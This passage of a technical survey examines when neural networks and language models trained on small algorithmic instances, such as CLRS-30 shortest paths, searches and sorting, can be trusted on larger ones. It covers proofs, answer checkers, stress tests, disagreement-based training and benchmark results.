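The result rules out this way of guaranteeing that training on small graphs is enough for networks with sums, but it doesn't prove that they can't learn from them. A sum with the right weights counts neighbours exactly in graphs of every size.

### Learning from binary instructions

Nerem, Wittig and their colleagues assume that training gets close to the minimum. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that includes the training process, but only for infinitely wide networks. Each training example is a single instruction, not a graph, and pairs a pattern of bits in a node's memory with the bits that should replace it.

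After training, every node runs the same network on its own memory. The system works in rounds:

1. Many separately trained copies of the network process the node's bits, and the system averages their outputs.
2. A threshold turns each average into 0 or 1, which removes small errors before they can build up.
3. Each node sends part of its memory to its neighbours, where the incoming bits are added together.

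Each node writes only to its assigned slot so that messages don't mix. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, $D^2+1$ slots are enough to ensure that any two nodes within two steps of each other have different ones. For a maximum of three neighbours, ten slots are enough.

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that, with enough copies, this system executes breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The same holds for message flooding, which spreads a message through the whole graph, and for any other algorithm that fits in the nodes' memory and has nodes repeatedly compute and message their neighbours.

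The size of that memory limits the guarantee because, in their versions of the two searches and Bellman–Ford, every node needs its own number. With $l$ bits, there are at most $2^l - 1$ numbers, so ten bits allow at most 1,023 nodes. A larger graph needs longer vectors and new training. But the training set grows only in proportion to $l$, so doubling the training set is enough to go from about a thousand nodes to about a million. Message flooding doesn't need these numbers and works on graphs of any size, provided no node has more than $D$ neighbours.

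The number of copies that the proof requires grows faster with the number of neighbours, $D$. For breadth-first search, the main term grows as $D^6$, so doubling $D$ multiplies it by 64. Because the proof requires so many copies, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues trained networks only for message flooding. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as they added copies. For the other algorithms, they checked that the instructions were correct but did not train networks on them.

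The instructions are also a complete program that people wrote, so the network doesn't have to discover the algorithm. It learns to carry out each instruction reliably and to combine instructions on inputs it hasn't seen. Hints in CLRS-30 help less because they show the states an algorithm passes through but not the rules that produce those states.

### The assumptions in ordinary CLRS-30 training

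Ordinary CLRS-30 training doesn't meet the Bellman–Ford theorems' assumptions about the loss, the training graphs or the number of steps. It comes closest to meeting their assumptions about the architecture.

The theorems for networks of ordinary width require a low enough loss, and nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches it. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues criticize the result of Nerem and colleagues for this gap, and Wittig and colleagues acknowledge it in their own. But anyone can check whether a trained network's loss is low enough, because the lowest possible loss is known. In the theorem of Nerem and colleagues, it is $\eta$ times the smallest sufficient number of weights, and they report that their trained two-step network passed this check. The standard CLRS-30 loss combines errors on hints and answers but doesn't penalize extra weights, so a network with a loss close to zero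 may have learned a different rule that fits the same graphs. Many networks have shown this by scoring perfectly at 16 nodes and poorly at 64.

The usual message-passing network, which takes a maximum over messages, roughly matches Bellman–Ford. FloydNet uses a weighted average, which can only approximate a minimum. Experiments on CLRS-30 normally use the same architecture for all thirty tasks, and a network that matches one algorithm may not match the others.

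The training graphs are easier to change. For two steps, the paths used by Nerem and colleagues have edge lengths from 0 to 5, many exactly zero. CLRS-30 instead draws edge lengths at random between 0 and 1. Researchers could add the special paths to the random graphs, since the theorem allows extra training examples. But every extra node increases $M$, so the network would have to get closer to the minimum for the same guarantee.

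The theorems also fix the number of steps in advance, while CLRS-30 runs the processor for as many steps as the reference algorithm takes. Repeating a network that has learned $K$ steps gets around this, but the guaranteed accuracy falls. If each run of a two-step network can be off by 1%, then 63 steps, the most that a graph with 64 nodes can need, take 32 runs, and the possible error grows to

$$1.01^{32} - 1 \approx 37\%$$

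The measured errors grew much less than this over three runs, but only an exact network has a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows.

Together, these papers provide explicit training sets for only three of the thirty CLRS-30 tasks: Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search. The only such sets for the two searches are the binary instructions.

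## When can an answer on a large instance be trusted after training on small ones?

People can trust an answer on a large instance if they can check it directly, or if a proof covers the trained network at every size. Without either, they can test the network on specially built instances, look for large inputs outside its training range, or compare several trained networks. These tests catch many failures, but a network can pass them all and still be wrong. A high validation score at the training size is weaker evidence, because networks that score perfectly at that size can differ widely on larger inputs.

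### Checking distances and sorted lists

The graph used earlier to illustrate Bellman–Ford has four nodes. Its edges are S–A with length 1, S–B with length 5, A–B with length 2 and B–C with length 1. Suppose a network outputs the distances $d(S)=0$, $d(A)=1$, $d(B)=3$ and $d(C)=4$. Because all lengths are positive, three conditions are enough to prove these distances correct:

1. The source has distance 0.
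2. The distances at the two ends of an edge never differ by more than the edge's length.
3. Every other node has a neighbour that accounts for its distance, so that $d(v) = d(u) + w(u,v)$ for some neighbour $u$.

| Edge | Length | Distances at its ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| S–B | 5 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| A–B | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 3 and 4 | 1 |

No difference is larger than the edge's length, so the second condition holds. The difference equals the length on S–A, A–B and B–C, so A, B and C each have a neighbour that accounts for their distance.

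The second condition ensures that no distance is too large. Along the true shortest route, the network's distances can grow by at most the length of each edge, so they can't exceed the true distance. The third condition ensures that no distance is too small. From any node, we can step back to the neighbour that accounts for its distance, and repeat. The distance falls at every step, so the path can't loop and must end at S. This path is a real route whose length equals the distance the network gave, so the shortest route can't be longer than that.

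If the network had output 6 for C, the edge B–C would fail the second condition, because 6 and 3 differ by more than 1. An output of 3.5 would pass that condition but fail the third, since the route through B has length 4.

The proof works only if all lengths are positive. If B–C had length 0, the network could output 2 for both B and C. Each output would equal the other plus the length of B–C, and all three conditions would hold, even though both true distances are 3.

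On CLRS-30, networks output pointers instead of distances. A checker can follow the pointers back to the source and add up the edge lengths to get distances, which automatically satisfy the third condition. It then needs one comparison per edge, or at most about 11,800 for a SALSA-CLRS random graph with 1,600 nodes. If the pointers form a cycle, they never reach the source, and the checker rejects them immediately.

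A sorted list is even easier to check. If the input is [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] and the output is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the checker confirms that no item is larger than the next and that the output contains exactly the items of the input. Both tests are necessary, because [1, 2, 2, 4, 5] would pass only the first and [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] only the second. For 64 items, the first test takes 63 comparisons, while any method that sorts by comparing items needs about 296 on average.

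### Tasks that are easy or hard to check

For some tasks the answer alone is enough for a quick check. Others need extra evidence, which the benchmark's output format doesn't include.

| Task | Evidence besides the answer | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | None | Compares the chosen item with every other item |
| Topological sort | None | Confirms that every edge leads from an earlier node to a later one |
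| Minimum spanning tree | None | Confirms that the edges form a tree, and that no unused edge is shorter than an edge it could replace |
| Bridges | For each edge, a loop that contains it or a list of the nodes on one side of it | Follows the loop, or confirms that no other edge joins the two sides |
| Strongly connected components | Routes from one member of each component to the others and back, and an order of the components | Follows the routes, and confirms that edges between components only lead forwards |
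| Optimal binary search tree | The lowest cost for every stretch of the list | Recomputes the costs, which takes about as much work as solving the task |
| Largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another | No short evidence is known in general | Confirms that the nodes are connected, but not that no larger group exists |

On CLRS-30, these checks save little computation because the reference algorithms are fast. Dijkstra's algorithm takes only somewhat more work than checking its result. Checks are more useful when no fast exact method is known. For example, there is no known fast general method for colouring the nodes of a graph with three colours so that neighbours always differ, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each edge once. However, there is generally no short way to confirm a network's answer that no such colouring exists.

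An unreliable network can still be useful when its answers can be checked quickly. If it is right on 60% of large instances, the user can accept the answers that pass the check and use a slower exact method for the rest, without accepting any wrong answers.

### Tests that need large inputs but no answers

Some warning signs can be seen on large inputs without knowing the right answers. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend recording the range of every input and every aggregated message, first on the training graphs and then on larger ones. In their random graphs with 800 nodes, 71% of nodes had a neighbour-count input of at least 1.5, a value that only 0.4% of training nodes reached. Their networks that summed neighbours' vectors had a similar problem on the deep chains, where a node adds up 15 to 18 vectors, compared with a median of five in training.

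This audit would have flagged the input that caused the custom-built network to flood, but it doesn't show the value at which a particular network will fail. Among twelve copies trained on the same graphs, the six failing ones began to flood at input values between 1.4 and 2.0. Five of the six working copies began to fail only at values between 2.2 and 2.9, and the sixth didn't fail at any value up to 3.0. The audit can also miss a failure. Some of the benchmark's own networks flooded after a nearly fixed number of steps on both sparse and dense graphs, so Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend additional tests on deep graphs, including dense ones.

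Another test changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer, such as taking the square root of every number in a list to be sorted. If the network's pointers change, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Mohsenvand trained a network on depth-first search that was right on every standard test graph with 64 nodes. When he squared the position numbers in those graphs, which keeps their order, up to 669 of its 2,048 pointers changed. The same network made errors at 128 nodes, so the test at 64 nodes detected a problem that the accuracy score missed. However, his cold block passes such tests by design, even when its answers are wrong.

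### Instances with a known answer

Building an instance around a known answer gives a correct label without solving the instance. Mahdavi and colleagues did this in their Bridges test by joining two communities. The same method works at the training size, since two triangles joined by one or two edges have only six nodes.

In the standard Bellman–Ford test, the longest routes in the 64-node graphs have only four to seven edges. To test depth separately from size, Mohsenvand built chain-shaped graphs with the same number of nodes but much longer routes. A general block trained on eleven tasks got 50.9% of the pointers right on these graphs. But about 49% of the nodes can't be reached from the source and should point to themselves, so the network may have found hardly any of the routes.

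He also built instances of 2-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of two things to be true. A chain of implications, such as "if x then y" and "if y then z", can hide a contradiction. Half of the test instances came in pairs with the same structure. Only one instance in each pair contained a contradiction, and the length of the chain leading to it was known.

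In the tests, one network trained on instances with at most 16 variables found contradictions up to about 24 to 31 implications long but missed longer ones. Its accuracy was 77.34% at 64 variables and 55.47% at 500, where guessing would score 50%. Mohsenvand then trained three new networks with fewer loops and a lower learning rate. At 500 variables, they made one error in total, even though the hardest contradictions were 256 to 511 implications long.

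Such tests depend on someone knowing which features make an instance hard. They can also mislead if the instances built for them share some other pattern that a network can use.

### Training on cases where networks disagree

Networks can help to find their own hard cases. Mohsenvand applied this to strongly connected components, where his cold block scored 90.0%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from ordinary 16-node training graphs and change one edge at a time at random.
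2. Run saved networks from three seeds on each changed graph.
3. Keep the graphs on which they disagree, and use the reference algorithm to find the right answers.
4. Train a new network on a set in which half the graphs are disputed ones and half are standard.

The new networks scored 97.1% on graphs with 64 nodes. All the new training graphs had 16 nodes, so the method needs correct answers only for graphs of that size.

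One disputed graph shows the trouble the networks had been having with components that have several entry points, which are nodes that edges from other components lead to. After 14 edge changes, two networks correctly gave node 2 as the answer for three of the nodes, but the third network gave node 3, another entry point of the same component. Disagreements of this kind made up about a quarter of all disputed nodes. For components with at least five entry points, the share that the cold block got entirely right rose from 56% to 88%.

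Even after the gain, accuracy fell as the graphs grew, to 89.0% at 96 nodes and 80.0% at 128. Networks trained on graphs that Mohsenvand had designed by hand scored 95.0% and 87.4% at those sizes. He didn't run a second round, because the errors that remained at 64 nodes almost never appeared among the networks' disagreements on 16-node graphs. Disagreement on small graphs can reveal a mistake only if small graphs trigger it and the networks don't all make it.

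### Confidence and agreement as warnings

Work on neural algorithmic reasoners has mostly reported accuracy, not whether networks are less confident when they are wrong. The nearest evidence comes from classification. Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, turned images of handwritten digits into graphs, trained networks to recognise the digits, and tested them on rotated images. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell and the gap between confidence and accuracy, called calibration error, grew. This gap was clearly larger for a graph transformer than for a simpler message-passing network with similar accuracy.

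A pointer's probability also depends on input size, because it comes from a softmax over all candidates. Dispersion across more candidates can lower the probability even when the right answer's score leads by the same margin, so a confidence threshold chosen at 16 items doesn't mean the same thing at 64.

There is more direct evidence that agreement between separately trained networks can help identify correct answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes transformers that generate their own training answers for problems harder than those they have trained on. When five models multiplied five-digit by six-digit numbers, their answers were right 31% of the time on average. Among problems on which at least four of the five agreed, 93.3% of the answers were right.

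Requiring agreement leaves many problems without an answer. A correct answer passes only if at least four models produce it, so with an average accuracy of 31%, at most about 42% of the problems can have passed the test. About one in 15 of the accepted answers was still wrong.

Other experiments suggest when agreement between copies would be a useful check. After 80 loops on the map of 250 towns, one copy of the general block had 135 towns right and another had 27, so they must have disagreed on at least 108 towns, and comparing them would have revealed a problem. In the breadth-first search experiments, six of 23 copies failed on deep chains, so the chance that three copies picked at random would all be failing ones is only about 1%.

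But networks can also agree on a wrong answer if training leads them all to the same wrong rule. On task scheduling, the general block learned a wrong rule about large deadlines that fitted every training input. Its three seeds scored between 88.84% and 89.07%, so they may well have made many of the same mistakes.

A state that keeps changing isn't a reliable warning either. On the 250-town map, where the general block made many errors, less than 2% of its state was changing with each loop at the end. On a map of 49 towns, about 8% was still changing at loop 16, even though the block's answers had been correct for every town since loop 3.

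### Language models on the same tasks

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the CLRS-30 tasks into text. For insertion sort, the prompt contains the list [5 2 4 3 1], and the model has to write the list after each insertion and then the final sorted list. To keep the text short, the benchmark prints only the variable that becomes the answer, not the algorithm's full state.

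The paper's main experiment trained Google's Gemma 2B on all thirty tasks at selected sizes. A second version used randomised position encodings, which expose the model to a wider range of position numbers during training. The tests covered the training sizes, sizes between them, and larger sizes up to 64 where the text fitted. Each size had five fresh test sets of 125 examples. An answer counted only if the whole string was correct.

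Randomised positions helped, but accuracy still fell quickly beyond the largest training size, and the paper concludes that the models "barely extrapolate at all". Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model given two solved examples but no special training, did worse than the trained Gemma models. The paper contrasts these results with graph networks that work at four times their training size. However, the graph networks' usual score gives credit for each correct pointer, so part of the difference may come from the stricter scoring of the text answers.

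Current models do far better on the same text format. In Mohsenvand's November 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63 of 64 questions with 64-item inputs exactly right. The eight tasks included quickselect and depth-first search, on which many specialised networks do poorly.

Results on other graph questions are less uniform. In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested mostly open-weight models from 2025 on nine tasks, using 8- to 160-node parts of real networks. Most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. The strongest did much better at moderate sizes. At 31 to 50 nodes, for example, the majority answer of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large Chinese model, was right 97% of the time. The table shows the average over the nine tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI.

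| Nodes | Majority of several answers is right (%) | At least one answer is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 31–50 | 49 | 68 |
| 51–80 | 38 | 49 |
| 81–120 | 28 | 43 |
| 121–160 | 14 | 24 |

At every size, the model sometimes found the right answer but gave a wrong one more often, so agreement among one model's repeated answers is a poor guide to whether they are correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models spent much of their reasoning checking their own work but rarely corrected mistakes by doing so. An external check that takes little compute could identify the right answer in some of these cases, but most of the nine tasks require only a number, such as the size of the largest group, which is hard to check on its own.

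*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight newer models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. The models read descriptions of recent scientific papers and their references, then had to determine whether a chain of citations connected two of the papers. This is the reachability problem that breadth-first search solves. The test included false trails as long as the true path, so that a model couldn't simply follow the only available link.

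When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models never counted the reachable papers correctly. The text contained every fact the models needed, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

These results don't contradict GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, because Astra is a newer model and each of its prompts included two solved examples and listed the graph compactly instead of spreading it over many descriptions. But the results show that a high score on a problem in one format doesn't guarantee a high score on the same problem in another.

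In GraphNIAH, a "yes" is also easier to check than a "no". For a "yes", a model could list the chain of citations, and a reader could confirm each link. For a "no", the model would have to list every paper reachable from the first one, and the reader would have to confirm that none of the listed papers cites a paper outside the list.

### Writing a program instead of an answer

A language model can also write a program and have a computer run it. A correct program works at every size, and its user can test it on small instances with known answers. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of writing code from the benefit of running it. They tested six language models on 40 tasks, including some from CLRS-30 and some with no known fast solution.

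| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.2 |
| The model writes a program and works through it in words | 17.4 |
| The model writes the same program and a computer runs it | 48.8 |

Writing the program without running it made almost no difference, so the gain came from reliable execution. The advantage grew as the tasks became harder. On 33% of attempts, running the program gave the right answer when working through it did not, and the reverse happened on 1.6%. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models would probably score higher with every method.

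Even when a computer ran the code, more than half of the answers were wrong. Passing tests on small instances doesn't prove a program correct either, but a program is much easier to inspect than a trained network, and it doesn't build up small errors from step to step.

### Training language models on easy questions

Some studies report that language models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones, which seems to conflict with the failures on CLRS-30. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to answer easy questions may not improve its answers to hard ones, but that a reward model (which scores other models' answers) trained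 on easy questions can still be useful on hard ones. This resembles the advantage of checking an answer over finding it, but a reward model is itself a trained network, so unlike the exact checks for distances and sorted lists, it can be wrong on hard questions.

Kordi and colleagues' own results are less favourable. Instead of asking people which questions are hard, they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. Their formula gives a model of ability $\theta$ the following chance of answering a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly:

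$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when a model's ability equals the question's difficulty and 73% when its ability is one unit higher. Each set of questions was divided into ten difficulty levels, and seven models were trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. At larger gaps in difficulty, the benefit shrank and some models did worse than before training.

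The language models in these studies were pretrained on a large amount of text, so they may already contain much of the knowledge that the hard questions require. Training on the easy questions may mainly teach them to use it. By contrast, a neural algorithmic reasoner trained on CLRS-30 usually starts with random weights, so everything it learns about the task comes from the small instances.

"Hard" also means something different for exam questions than it does on CLRS-30. A hard exam question can be as short as an easy one and need no more steps, only a less familiar fact or idea. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for language models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. On CLRS-30, harder instances are larger, so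 they have longer runs, closer competitors and numbers outside the training range.

The standard for success is also lower. A model can match one trained on hard questions and still get many of them wrong, whereas a single wrong pointer makes a sorted list incorrect.

Two experiments test pretrained language models on problems that do get harder with size. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training Qwen models on 802 problems whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total. Every training method improved results on larger problems except plain supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The best method was a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the better of its own attempts. So training on small instances can help a pretrained model with larger ones, but the improvement is far from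 a guarantee that its answers are right.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two small pretrained transformers on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. On Block World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the better model solved 97% of new puzzles at the training sizes and 81% of the larger ones. Pretraining was essential for this result. It made no difference on River Crossing, where every move must keep the whole group safe, and neither model solved a puzzle of any size. On Tower of Hanoi and a game of jumping checkers, the models solved almost no nontrivial puzzles even at the training sizes, so only Block World provides much evidence about how training on small puzzles carries over to larger ones.
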